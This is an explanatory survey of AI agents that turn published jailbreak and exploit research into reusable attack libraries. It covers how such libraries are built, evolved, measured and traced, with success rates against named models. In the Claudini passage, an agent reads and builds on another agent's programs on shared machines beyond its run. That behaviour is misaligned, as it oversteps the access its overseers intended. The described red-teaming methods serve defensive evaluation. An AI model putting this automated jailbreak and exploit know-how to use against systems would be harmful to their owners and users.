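# AI agents that build reusable attack libraries from published security research

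## Published attacks, red teaming and agents with memory

Since 2025, researchers have built AI agents that read published papers about attacks, turn the methods into reusable packages and run those packages against test targets. An agent is a language model that plans, uses tools and acts over many steps with little human input. Some of these systems attack other AI models, and others attack ordinary software. Most come out of red teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. A stored attack works the same way whoever runs it, so these systems are dual-use, meaning people can use them to protect systems or to attack them.

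### Why researchers publish attacks

Researchers publish attacks so that developers can fix a weakness and others can test for it. In work on AI models, developers also use published attacks to measure how well their defences hold, and benchmarks rank models by how often the attacks succeed, as Mu (2026) notes in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) give the usual justification in *AutoDAN-Turbo*, that automated attacks let developers check a model's behaviour under hostile conditions before real adversaries do. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) make the same case in *AutoRedTeamer* but worry that tools like theirs could push attacks ahead of defences.

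A typical attack paper describes a suspected weakness, a procedure for exploiting it, results on some targets and sometimes code. These parts are often incomplete. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature on attacks against AI models and found that papers frequently define success ambiguously and that the accompanying code often omits the success calculation. Small choices about settings and scoring can also change a result, which was one motive for *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a system that turns attack papers into runnable tests. Turning a paper into a working test has therefore taken skilled labour, which the newer agents take over.

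### Jailbreaks and exploits

A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets an AI model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. An exploit is code, or a series of steps, that takes advantage of a specific flaw in software. Researchers often show that a software flaw is real with a proof of concept, which is a minimal working exploit.

Exploits and jailbreaks differ mainly in what they depend on. An exploit needs a particular flaw in a particular program, and it stops working on any machine that has the vendor's fix, though many machines go without the fix for a long time. Security people call a known flaw with an available fix an n-day. A jailbreak depends on how a developer trained a model and on the guards around it, such as filters. There is usually no single faulty line of code to correct, so the developer retrains the model or adds a filter, and the attack may then succeed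 less often without failing altogether. Slides by Vassilev on the website of the US standards agency NIST use an official term broader than "jailbreak", "misuse", for deliberately getting round the technical restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use.

A jailbreak can partly carry over from one model to another. Liu and colleagues had an agent collect 21 strategies while attacking Llama-2-7B, then used the unchanged collection on six other models. It succeeded on 27.5 percent of requests to Llama-2-7B and on 31.8 to 48.0 percent of requests to the others.

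It is also harder to tell whether a jailbreak has succeeded than whether an exploit has. A tester can usually check mechanically whether an exploit crashed the program or gave the attacker access, but somebody has to read the response to a jailbreak and decide whether it really provides what was requested.

### Attack success rate

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts or test goals that a judge counts as successful. The judge is usually another AI model but may be a person. The model under attack is called the target model.

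Suppose a tester makes 5 attempts at each of 10 goals, and the judge accepts 8 of the 50 attempts, spread across 4 goals. The attack success rate (ASR) is 16 percent if counted by attempts (8 of 50) and 40 percent if counted by goals with at least one success (4 of 10). If a stricter judge rejects 3 of the 8 successes, leaving one of those 4 goals with none, the rates drop to 10 and 30 percent, even though the target model's answers haven't changed.

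The number of tries matters most when one success per goal is enough. If each try independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Chouldechova and colleagues applied this to a published comparison in which one method scored 0.89 and another scored 0.31. The higher-scoring method had 392 answers per prompt to choose from, while the other had only one. With 392 tries, even a 1 percent chance per try gives about a 98 percent chance of at least one success.

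They also tested Llama 2 7B by asking 160 supposedly harmful questions without a jailbreak and drawing 50 answers to each. For 83 percent of the questions, at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier study of the same questions had reported 31 percent for a single try without a jailbreak and 88 percent for its best jailbreak. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83 and 88 percent is only approximate, but much of the jailbreak's apparent advantage may have come from repeated tries. An agent with a large collection of attacks also gets many tries at each goal, so a fair comparison would give the simpler method just as many.

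Results also vary with the judge. Mu ran six widely used automated judges on the same two sets of human-labelled answers. In one set, people had marked 73 of 330 answers (22 percent) as successful jailbreaks. The JailbreakBench judge agreed with the human labels 85.5 percent of the time, but its published error figures imply that it counted about 85 successes, about 30 of which people had marked as failures. The figures for JADES, the best judge, imply about 77 successes, 10 of them wrong. Both totals are closer to the human count than these errors would suggest, because wrongly accepted answers partly make up for successes the judge missed. Each dataset came from a team that had also proposed one of the judges, which might have favoured that team's judge, but JADES did best on the other team's data as well as on its own.

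Errors of this kind can also distort comparisons between models. If α is the true success rate, the rate a judge reports will on average be

reported ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of real successes that the judge accepts and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two models that both have a true rate of 50 percent, and a judge that is right 80 percent of the time on each. The reported rates can still be 60 and 46 percent, because the judge leans towards acceptance with one model and towards rejection with the other.

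The choice of target model can outweigh every other factor in an attack's success rate, so a rate quoted without its target is almost meaningless. Using the same attacking model and benchmark, Liu and colleagues report a success rate of 100 percent against Orca 2 7B, a small open model, and 1.6 percent against Anthropic's Claude 2.1.

### How agents keep knowledge

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's work as a loop. The agent takes in the task, looks up relevant information, reasons, plans, chooses an action, carries it out, observes the result and reviews its own output before repeating the loop. Simple agents skip some of these stages. Memory is separate from the loop and lasts from one round or session to the next.

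Such memory is separate from the model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that many of the largest gains in agent reliability have come from moving knowledge out of the weights into stores that people can inspect and agents can reuse. The model can then look up a procedure instead of working it out each time, and adding an entry requires no retraining.

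The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes between storing raw records of past cases, strategies distilled from them, and skills in the form of executable code. An early and harmless example of the last is *Voyager* (2023), an agent that played Minecraft by writing small programs. It proposed a task for itself, retrieved any saved programs that might help, and made up to four attempts at writing new code. It added the code to its library if a checking step confirmed that the task was done.

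The word "skill" has since come to mean, more specifically, a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to carry out a procedure. Anthropic introduced the common format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* and made it an open standard in December 2025. Each skill is a folder containing a main text file and, optionally, other documents and scripts. When the agent starts, it sees only the name and a short description of each skill. It reads the main file if the task seems to call for it, and opens the other files only as needed. Anthropic's example is a skill for filling in PDF forms, which includes a script that the agent can run, without reading the code, to extract a form's fields.

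Reusable skills do not always improve an agent's work. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026), a study of about 138,000 public skill files, cites a benchmark in which carefully prepared skills raised task completion by 16.2 percentage points, while skills that agents wrote for themselves brought no measurable benefit. This is a reason to ask who or what wrote the entries in any attack library, and whether anyone checked them.

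Many security agents could serve either attackers or defenders. Among the 274 papers in their survey, Shahriar and colleagues count 113 systems that apply agents to security tasks. Of these, 60 (53.1 percent) have capabilities that are directly offensive or broadly dual-use. This category includes both bug-finding tools, which defenders run on their own code, and a generator of malware that evades detection. The figure is a fair guide to how often builders face the dual-use question, but it doesn't measure actual misuse. Shahriar and colleagues also found that 39 of 47 purely offensive systems could plan and carry out a whole task with little or no human approval, compared with 5 of 35 purely defensive ones.

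### From hand-built collections to agents that read papers

Attack collections existed before these agents. Exploit frameworks such as Metasploit have long packaged many software exploits behind one interface. Programmers built comparable collections for AI models by hand, including EasyJailbreak, Microsoft's PyRIT and NVIDIA's Garak. By May 2026, the number of techniques had grown too fast for any operator to keep up, according to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*.

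AutoDAN-Turbo, from 2024, is an agent that repeatedly attacks target models and saves short written descriptions of the strategies that raise its score. With Llama-3-70B as the attacking model, it accumulated 56 strategies and reached an attack success rate of 88.5 percent on GPT-4 Turbo, measured on HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 harmful requests. Liu and colleagues then added seven human-designed strategies from academic papers. The success rate rose to 93.4 percent, and the library grew by 14 entries to 70, with only seven of them from the additions. The benefit is less clear with a smaller attacking model, because the paper gives two different starting rates, 83.8 and 73.8 percent, and the rate after the additions, 81.9 percent, falls between them.

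In that experiment people still chose the papers and entered the strategies. AutoRedTeamer, which appeared in 2025, handed the job to an agent. One part of the system searches the academic literature for recent attack papers and writes code for methods it judges promising. Another part runs the tests and keeps a record of what has worked. Zhou, Wu and colleagues started the library with four attacks designed by people, and the agent added eight, some taken from papers and some new. They tested it on 240 HarmBench prompts, alongside AutoDAN-Turbo:

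| Target model | AutoDAN-Turbo, ASR | AutoRedTeamer, ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.02 | 0.28 |

By the paper's own figures, AutoRedTeamer tied with AutoDAN-Turbo on Mixtral and had a lower success rate on GPT-4o, which also served as the judge, though the paper describes AutoRedTeamer as having the higher rate on every model. The difference in the number of language model calls needed before testing began is more striking. AutoRedTeamer needed 82, and AutoDAN-Turbo about 60,000. Finding methods in the literature seems to have taken far fewer calls than rediscovering them by trial and error.

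On Llama-3.1-70B, the four human-designed attacks alone reached 0.75, the agent's additions alone reached 0.78, and the full library reached 0.82 (the paper's text gives 0.86 for the full library, but its tables give 0.82). If this test used all 240 prompts, the full library's gain over the human-designed attacks is about 17 prompts on a single model. The agent's additions alone lead the human-designed attacks by about seven prompts, which is too few to rank them higher.

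By 2026 agents had also begun choosing and running attacks from large existing collections. Help Net Security describes an agent from the security firm Dreadnode that a single operator used to run 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, with a reported success rate of 85 percent. Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5 model both composed the attacks and judged the results.

The 2026 systems that read papers start with many more attacks than AutoRedTeamer's four. *Paper2Skill* (2026) evaluates 30 skills converted from jailbreak papers. *RedDarwin* (2026) starts with 47 published methods, stores them as editable skills, and then revises and combines them.

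## What a reusable attack template is

An attack template is a stored, general form of an attack method that a person or an agent can apply to new goals or targets without going back to the paper that described it. Templates can be skills, as in *Paper2Skill* and *RedDarwin*, or programs with a standard interface. An attack library is a collection of templates that an agent can search and apply.

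A saved prompt usually isn't a reusable template, because it contains only the text somebody used for one request and not the method they used to write it, so the next request means starting again. *JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that leaves out the prompts found in its sources and keeps general procedures, each with an account of when it applies and how to use it. Similarly, Anthropic's skill for PDF forms works on any form, whereas a completed form doesn't help with the next one. A prompt with a blank for the request is a borderline case, because it can be used for new goals but doesn't include guidance on when to use it.

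A paper's summary covers the idea and the results but tends to leave out settings and the order of the steps, so anyone who wants to use the method has to open the paper. But the amount of detail needed depends on the reader. AutoDAN-Turbo's library consists of short descriptions of strategies, which worked as templates because the attacking model could fill in the rest, but a weaker model might get nothing from them.

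The code that researchers release with an attack paper runs their experiment, often with their dataset, target model and scoring built in. It becomes a template once the goal and the target are inputs the user can change. When *Jailbreak Foundry* converted 19 such codebases to a common format, the total fell from 22,714 lines to 9,549, mainly because the new versions dropped each paper's testing code.

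A benchmark entry, such as a single HarmBench request, sets a goal and contains no method. *Paper2Skill* makes the division explicit. A skill *s* and a goal *b* produce a case *x*, which is the message or series of messages for one test. The case then goes to a target model *t*, and a judge *j* scores the answer to give a result *r*:

(*s*, *b*) → *x*, then (*x*, *t*, *j*) → *r*

Only *s* is an attack template. The case doesn't depend on the target, so a tester can send the same case to several models.

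Agents also keep notes on what they learned in earlier sessions, which are harder to classify. *When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which an agent attempted hacking exercises with different kinds of written help. The templates were human-written procedures, sorted by type of flaw, with conditions for use and adjustable steps. The lessons came from earlier debugging sessions. On one exercise, the agent succeeded in two of three tries with the templates alone, and in one of three when it also had the lessons and some navigation files. The original experimenters attributed the lower result to a lesson that the agent applied where it didn't fit. Three tries are far too few to prove that the lessons did harm, but the case shows why a usable template needs to state when it applies.

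### Jailbreak Foundry: attacks as program modules

*Jailbreak Foundry*, which appeared in February 2026 and was revised in July, stores each attack as a code module. Three agents produce each module. A planner reads the paper, along with any official code, and writes a specification. A coder writes and tests the module. An auditor then compares the module with the specification line by line and accepts it only if nothing is missing or different. Otherwise the coder revises it, for a limited number of rounds. Because the auditor only reads the code, a separate test script also has to run on at least one example without basic errors. The system then runs the attack under conditions as close as possible to those in the paper and compares its success rate with the one the paper reports.

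The researchers rebuilt 30 attacks this way, all from papers with results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, two public sets of harmful requests. They had official code for 22 of the attacks and only the paper's text for the other eight. Having the code helped in a smaller comparison. Each module took 28.2 minutes on average (median 25, range 3 to 96). According to the paper, attacks added to a framework by hand have arrived weeks or months after publication. That delay includes time when nobody was working on the attack, so it doesn't measure the labour saved.

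The modules all rely on a framework of 2,014 lines that handles routine matters such as logging and calls to models. On average 82.5 percent of a module was shared code, but this figure counts the whole framework again for every module:

shared fraction = 2,014 / (2,014 + the module's own lines)

Merging variants of the same attack leaves 26 modules. Each has between 101 and 1,385 lines of its own code, with a mean of about 457. Averaging the formula over all 26 gives 82.5 percent. If the framework is counted once for the whole library, it makes up only 14.5 percent of the code (2,014 of 13,895 lines). The 82.5 percent is therefore a guide to how little new code another attack needs, and doesn't mean the attacks resemble one another.

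The team also ran all 30 attacks on ten target models, using AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge. Most of these models were not the ones the modules had been checked on, so this tested reuse directly. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 78.8 percent on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 29.5 percent on GPT-5.1 and 9.1 percent on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. On GPT-5.1, the rates for individual attacks ranged from 0 to 94 percent. An attack that scores 0 on a model is still a template, because the criterion is whether a user can apply it there, not whether it succeeds.

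### Paper2Skill: attacks as instructions with sources

*Paper2Skill*, from November 2026, stores written instructions, whereas *Jailbreak Foundry* stores code. A language model reads a research paper and fills in a structured record of the method, including its conditions, the order of its steps and the parts that may vary. The record links the main claims to the passages that support them, so a reviewer can check doubtful claims against the source. Fixed rules then turn the record into a skill without a language model, so the same record always gives the same skill.

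For 21 of the 30 skills (one per paper), each test is a scripted conversation of several messages, and for the other nine it is a single message. The target's replies stay in the conversation but don't change the script. This limits what the system can copy, because some published methods choose each message based on the last reply. According to the paper, these methods would need extra machinery.

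Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote the test cases from the skills. Each skill had 160 tests on each of three target models, or 4,800 tests per model. The pooled attack success rate (ASR) was 90.56 percent on DeepSeek V4 Pro, 31.25 percent on GPT-5.5 and 11.44 percent on Claude Opus 4.8. The library was the same for all three models, so the differences come from the targets and from how the judge scores their answers.

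The judge was Qwen3Guard, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe. An answer counted as a success if the judge labelled it unsafe and did not detect a refusal. An answer can meet that standard without helping with the original request. There is also no reported success rate for the same requests sent without a skill, so some of the 90.56 percent may reflect how readily DeepSeek V4 Pro answers harmful requests in general.

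A further experiment looked at the skills' contents. The score for fidelity combines two fractions. Precision (*P*) is the share of a skill's claims about the method that the paper supports, and recall (*R*) is the share of the paper's core facts that the skill keeps, with half credit for partial matches in both. The score is

fidelity = 100 × 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The full system scored about 88, with *P* at 0.90 and *R* at 0.86. Skills built without the structured record scored 69, and skills built with the record but without source links scored 77. Three of the 30 skills the full system built in this test still contained at least one severe error.

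The comparison is weaker than those scores make it look. The full system's skills came from an archive, while the researchers built the other two sets from scratch using short excerpts of the papers. They could not confirm that the archived skills had been built with equivalent excerpts, settings or numbers of attempts. The full system may have scored higher partly because it had more of each paper to read. Another weakness is that language models did the scoring.

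### Measuring whether a copy is faithful

A program can run without doing what the paper describes. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, treats code that runs as much weaker evidence than code that reproduces a paper's numbers. Of the works it covers, 83 percent released code, but only 38 percent released the random seeds and logs that would help others check the results. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) requires every replicated result to have a successful run and a recorded comparison with the paper's claim, regardless of what the agent reports in its final message.

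For attack papers, the number to reproduce is usually the attack success rate (ASR). *Paper2Skill* made this comparison for six of its methods, using the same benchmarks and target models as the original papers where it could:

| Method (paper's abbreviation) | Tests | Original ASR, % | Skill's ASR, % | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEA | 520 | 90.38 | 79.81 | −10.57 |
| FITD | 100 | 88.00 | 82.00 | −6.00 |
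| ICE | 520 | 72.60 | 84.42 | +11.82 |
| GPP | 520 | 71.20 | 71.15 | −0.05 |
| LSR | 200 | 28.00 | 65.50 | +37.50 |
| SSR | 100 | 87.00 | 53.00 | −34.00 |

Across the six skills, the mean absolute difference, which ignores signs, is about 16.7 points (99.94 / 6). This describes how far a typical skill landed from its source better than the signed average of −0.22 points (−1.30 / 6). The signed average makes the copying look nearly perfect only because large differences with opposite signs cancel out. Without LSR, it would be −7.8.

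Random variation in which tests were chosen can't explain the two largest gaps. The standard error is about 3 points for 200 tests at a rate of 65.5 percent, and about 5 points for 100 tests at 53 percent. The skill may instead have changed the method, the model that wrote the cases may have been more capable than the one in the original study, or the judge may have applied a different standard. The researchers ran each method only once, and they say that the close averages do not show equal effectiveness.

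The rates also depend on how one counts missing results. Of the 1,960 planned tests, 1,490 succeeded, 271 failed, and 199 had no definite result. *Paper2Skill* counts those 199 as failures, which gives a pooled success rate of 76.0 percent. If all 199 had succeeded, the rate would be 86.2 percent.

*Jailbreak Foundry* came closer to the original rates. Across the 30 attacks, the average difference was +0.26 points, and the paper gives the mean absolute difference as 5.7 points. Three of the differences in its table don't match the rates beside them. Recalculating from the rates leaves the average at +0.26 and raises the mean absolute difference to 5.9. Fourteen attacks came out above the original rate, 14 came out below it and two matched it. Six differed by more than 10 points, and the differences ranged from −16 to +20.

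The checking procedure pushed the average up. If a rebuilt attack fell more than 10 points short of the original, the system tried again and kept the new version if it did at least as well. It made no matching correction when an attack came out too strong. The extra attempt raised six attacks by 8.6 points on average, so without it the overall average would have been 0.26 − (6 × 8.6) / 30, or about −1.5 points.

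Matching success rates on every attack would not prove that the copies were faithful, because two different methods can have the same rate. This is especially likely when rates are high. Half of the 30 original rates were above 90 percent, and any effective attack would have a rate close to those.

An experiment in *Paper2Skill* shows how little a success rate can reveal about a skill's content. The researchers built skills from different extracts of the same nine papers and ran 180 tests with each kind of extract on GPT-4o. Skills built from a single paragraph describing the method succeeded in 35.0 percent of tests, and those built from a single paragraph of background succeeded in 32.2 percent, a difference of five tests. The model that wrote the cases presumably drew on what it already knew, at least with the background paragraphs.

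Direct inspection is more informative. *Jailbreak Foundry* compared four of its modules with the original code by hand, on eight criteria such as the order of steps and the stopping rules. All four passed, scoring between 12 and 16 out of 16. One that had beaten the original success rate by 13.5 percentage points had minor discrepancies in its settings and in the state it kept between steps. The other 26 attacks had only the automated audit.

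Both comparisons with the original papers use old target models, because a fair comparison has to use the model attacked in the original paper. For *Jailbreak Foundry* that was GPT-4 or GPT-4o in 28 of 30 cases, and for *Paper2Skill* it was GPT-4, GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini in all six. A close match shows that a copy resembles its source, but not how well either would work against a current model. Commercial models behind an interface can also vary from run to run, so an exact match isn't possible even in principle. In three cases *Jailbreak Foundry* also had to replace the original paper's human judges with GPT-4o.

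### Cheap to build, expensive to use

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and providers charge by the token. *Paper2Skill* used 198,997 tokens to build the six skills in the comparison above, or about 33,166 each. About a quarter of those tokens went to three attempts that were cut off and had to be repeated. *Jailbreak Foundry* used about 3.86 million tokens per attack in a sample of 12, roughly 116 times as many as *Paper2Skill* used per skill.

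The two figures cover different work. *Jailbreak Foundry* produces working code that it has already tested and repaired, while *Paper2Skill* produces instructions that a model still has to turn into messages for every new goal. Much of *Paper2Skill*'s token use therefore comes from applying the template rather than building it. Generating one test case took about 70,317 tokens on average, more than twice as many as building the skill. For the three methods with 520 tests each, generating all the cases took between 810 and 1,410 times as many tokens as building the skill.

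| Stage in *Paper2Skill* (six methods) | Tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Building the skills | 198,997 | 33,166 per skill |
| Generating the test cases | 137,820,963 | 70,317 per planned test |
| Target models' part in the tests | 3,932,110 | 2,006 per planned test |
| Judging | 3,339,146 | 1,704 per planned test |

After about 54 test cases, the tokens spent on one skill pass the 3.86 million that *Jailbreak Foundry* needs to build a module:

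(3,860,000 − 33,166) / 70,317 ≈ 54

This leaves out the resources the finished module uses when it runs, so it does not show which system uses fewer overall. It does show that the advantage at the building stage disappears well before the end of a full benchmark such as AdvBench, which has 520 requests. Someone who wants only a handful of cases would still save a great deal.

Token counts are an imperfect measure of cost because about 80 percent of the tokens in case generation were cached input, text that the provider had recently processed and could reuse, usually at a lower price. Excluding cached input, a case took about 14,400 tokens and a *Jailbreak Foundry* module took about 620,000. A tester can spread the cost of a case by sending it to several target models. One method used far more tokens than the rest, about 229,000 per case, while the other five averaged between 59,000 and 64,000.

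### Exploit modules for software

Many software exploits are public, but they too are hard to reuse because they are written in different programming languages, need different supporting software and often lack instructions. *Shell or Nothing* (Mai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents TermiAgent, an agent for penetration testing, which means trying to break into a computer system with permission. Part of TermiAgent automatically turns public exploits into modules, each with a short manual for the agent. If an exploit is a script, its module also includes a container, which is a package of everything the script needs to run.

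The process began with the 228,139 flaws recorded between 2015 and 2025 under Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the standard public numbering system for software flaws. Of these, 31,332 looked as if they might let an attacker run code on another machine. A search of the code-hosting site GitHub and several rounds of filtering left 2,185 collections of exploit code, covering 694 flaws. TermiAgent's process turned 1,378 of these collections into modules. Mai and colleagues then added 1,077 exploits from Metasploit, the conventional exploit framework, with matching manuals. The agent broke into more test machines with the GitHub modules than without them.

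Some packaged exploits do not work. In a separate check, the researchers ran the process on 231 collections of code for 30 flaws, and it produced a complete package for 89.1 percent of the collections. They then picked one collection at random for each flaw and tested its exploit by hand against a vulnerable system. The exploit worked for 19 of the 30 flaws (63.3 percent). With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 78 percent, or roughly 630 to 1,080 working modules out of 1,378. It may be even lower, because the 30 flaws were easier to package than most. Mai and colleagues also say that the process cannot handle very large or fragmented code, or exploits that require a person to use a graphical interface.

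These modules are more limited templates than jailbreak skills, which accept new goals as well as new targets. A user can apply a module to any machine that has the relevant flaw, without going back to the original code.

Newer systems can start with less information. CVE-GENIE, which Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) present in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, starts from a flaw's public entry, gathers related material, rebuilds the vulnerable software and produces an exploit and a way to check it. It succeeded on 428 of 841 flaws (51 percent), at an average cost of $2.77 each. *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (2026) presents a system that writes proofs of concept from descriptions of flaws. The system succeeded on 82.9 percent of one test set and 54.3 percent of another, and human reviewers found its code about as readable and reusable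 as human-written code.

*NICE* (2026) describes a format for sharing recipes that recreate a vulnerable system and that a computer can check. To test the format, its developers had language model agents write recipes for a sample of 110 flaws that already had public proofs of concept.

The FORGE system (Shaikh, 2026) goes further towards general templates. It keeps five stores of knowledge that grow as it moves from one flaw to the next, some organised by type of flaw and others by software package. There is plenty of scope for reuse within packages, since 536 of the 841 flaws in CVE-GENIE's dataset share a package with at least one other. FORGE reached at least its lowest level of success on 409 of 603 flaws from that dataset (67.8 percent), at $1.50 each.

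FORGE's success rate isn't directly comparable with CVE-GENIE's 51 percent, because CVE-GENIE rebuilds the original software, while FORGE writes a small application around the vulnerable package and designs it to be exploitable. FORGE's lowest level of success also requires only that the attack trigger the flaw, and its two higher levels require real damage and full control. Most of FORGE's failures came before the attack began. It built and started an application for 424 of the 603 flaws, and its attacks reached at least the lowest level on 96.5 percent of those.

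## What an attack lineage is

An attack lineage is a record of which paper or earlier attack a stored attack came from, and of what people or agents later derived from it. It can contain source links, which connect a stored attack to the paper that described the method, and parent links, which connect it to an earlier attack that an agent revised or combined with another to produce it.

Source links let a reviewer compare the stored version of a method with the original, and they credit the researchers who devised it. *Paper2Skill* links to individual passages so that reviewers can make this comparison. The inventory in *RedDarwin* lists the authors and month of each published attack in its library, starting in August 2023.

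Parent links help an agent continue its search because they show which changes have worked or failed. For each candidate, *RedDarwin* records the parents, the change the agent made, the result it expected and the test results.

A descendant is harder to check than a copy of a published attack. A copy should come close to the success rate in its paper, but no paper gives a rate for a new mixture of two methods. To check a descendant, a reviewer can only follow its parent links back to the copies and check those.

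### Recorded and inferred descent

Analysts who study malware usually have only the finished programs, so they have to reconstruct descent. *MalTree* (Amalan, Smaragdakis and Viering, 2026) built family trees for 103,883 malware samples from 538 families by measuring how similar the samples were in structure and behaviour. Every ancestor in these trees is a hypothesis. The paper tested the trees by comparing the order of descent with the dates on which the samples first reached VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files. The two orders agreed 87 percent of the time, whereas guessing which of two samples came first would be right about half the time. The dates are only a proxy, since a sample may circulate for a while before anyone submits it.

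Source code makes copying easier to trace. In *MASCOT*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) collected 6,032 specimens of Windows malware from GitHub, reviewed them by hand and built genealogies from the code they shared. They looked at 20 programs that had reused code from the well-known malware Mydoom. Ten contained the same two types of coding defect, compared with 6 percent of all the C and C++ specimens, which suggests that defects are copied along with the code. Errors could spread through an attack library in the same way. If a skill misstates its source paper, its descendants inherit the mistake, and the parent links show which skills to recheck.

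An attack library can record each attack's parents when the attack is created, but the record may be incomplete. *RedDarwin* lists ten skills as having no fixed parent, although the agent that wrote them could consult the existing library. *Claudini* (2026), in which agents write and revise attack programs, gives a clearer example. One agent noticed that another agent's run was using the same computers, read the other agent's latest programs and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and resumed it from an earlier point. If they had missed the copying, two related families of attacks would have looked independent.

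### What different systems keep

Most of these systems keep attack methods. *RedDarwin* stores each one as a skill with runnable code. JailbreakSkill, which Wen and colleagues released in August 2026, started with 16 skills drawn from papers, code repositories and websites, and adds new ones as it learns from failed attacks. *Claudini* keeps complete programs. Its agents start with more than 30 published methods and their results, and every program they write is added to the pool. These programs need access to the internals of the model they attack, so they don't work directly on a model available only through a company's interface.

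The agent in *RedEvoAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a fixed set of seven attack tools and doesn't change the attacks themselves. It retains only a short written guide to which tools to use and in what order. The guide is easy for a person to read, but it can't contain an attack that the tools don't already offer.

*Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemoAttack, a system that keeps many separate entries. Each entry describes an attack pattern and includes its ancestry, evidence of how well it has worked, and its status. A new entry is a candidate until there is enough evidence to make it active. The system retires entries that stop working and may later reactivate or eliminate them.

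*Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a library in which each entry explains why a type of AI agent is vulnerable, under what condition, and what evidence would refute the claim. If a tester has only a stored attack and it fails on a new system, they can't tell whether the weakness is absent or the attack is poorly suited to that system. With an explanation, the tester can check whether the condition is present. If it is and the attack still fails, that counts against the explanation.

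The system has to commit to an explanation before it designs the attack, so it can't make one up afterwards to fit the result. Mao and colleagues ended up with 117 explanations, with 574 confirmations and 85 refutations among them. A language model decides whether each run confirms the explanation, so the reliability of these counts depends on how accurately it reads the logs.

### Descendants of 47 published attacks

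The largest experiment in descent is *RedDarwin*, from October 2026. Its agent produced 72 candidates: one revision of each of the 47 published attacks, 15 combinations of two parents, and 10 skills without a fixed parent. It tested them with 50 AdvBench requests on four development targets, the models whose responses it could learn from. It kept the 65 candidates that outperformed their parents or, for skills without a fixed parent, related skills. Developing a candidate took about seven hours on average.

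Revision improved 44 of the 47 attacks and raised the mean success rate from 18.8 to 47.3 percent. The combinations beat their stronger parent by an average of 10.7 percentage points. On a sample of 100 answers, the automated judge counted 47 successes, slightly more than the two human reviewers, who counted 42 and 45.

The improvement was much smaller on GPT-5.6 Luna, the most resistant of the four models. The published rates for all 47 attacks average 5.3 percent before revision and 13.4 percent after. Five revised attacks account for 85 percent of that increase, and 18 of the 47 never succeeded on this model. The agent saw the results on these requests and models while revising the attacks, so the development figures reflect both real improvement and fitting to those requests and models.

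Some weak attacks had strong descendants. The attack that improved most succeeded in 1 of 200 tests before revision and 190 after. An old attack that rarely succeeds on current models may therefore still be worth revising.

A similar case among the combinations is harder to interpret. One combination succeeded in 36.5 percent of tests, 24 points below its stronger parent, and RedDarwin rejected it. The agent later used it as a parent of two more skills, which reached 82.5 and 100 percent. But the other parent of the 100 percent skill had six more children, with rates between 90.5 and 97 percent, so the rejected candidate may have contributed little to that result. The case still shows why a lineage has to include rejected attacks, since a record of only the survivors would omit a parent of both skills.

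Further revision doesn't always help. In a separate experiment, the agent revised four attacks four times each. Three improved beyond their first revision, but a later version of the fourth did worse than an earlier one.

### More skills or more tries

JailbreakSkill's 16 initial skills succeeded on more requests together than any one of them did alone. Wen and colleagues tried every skill once on each AdvBench and HarmBench request, against eight target models. At least one skill succeeded in 72.6 percent of cases, compared with 54.0 percent for the best single skill. The single-skill figure uses whichever skill turned out best for each model and benchmark, which raises it. However, the combined figure counts 16 tries at each request and the single-skill figure only one, so the 18.6-point gap doesn't measure the value of variety alone.

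The same problem affects the main result. In the first stage, JailbreakSkill made up to 10 tries at each request with its initial skills. In the second, an agent studied the failures and wrote new skills, and the system made up to 20 more tries at each unsolved request. Across five target models, average success rose by 17.5 points on AdvBench and 13.4 points on HarmBench, but the total number of tries allowed per request also rose from 10 to 30.

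Wen and colleagues also ran four earlier methods (PAIR, TAP, ReNeLLM and AutoDAN-Turbo) with both 10 and 30 tries, which gives a rough idea of what extra tries achieve without JailbreakSkill's new skills. Of the four, only AutoDAN-Turbo builds a library as it runs. The table shows the published success rates, averaged over the same five models.

| Method | AdvBench, 10 to 30 tries, % | Gain, points | HarmBench, 10 to 30 tries, % | Gain, points |
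|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 33.2 to 46.5 | 13.3 | 33.2 to 43.5 | 10.3 |
| TAP | 62.8 to 75.1 | 12.3 | 39.8 to 51.1 | 11.3 |
| ReNeLLM | 41.1 to 57.5 | 16.4 | 45.7 to 63.5 | 17.8 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 26.5 to 52.5 | 26.0 | 17.9 to 39.7 | 21.8 |
| JailbreakSkill | 56.7 to 74.2 | 17.5 | 54.5 to 67.9 | 13.4 |

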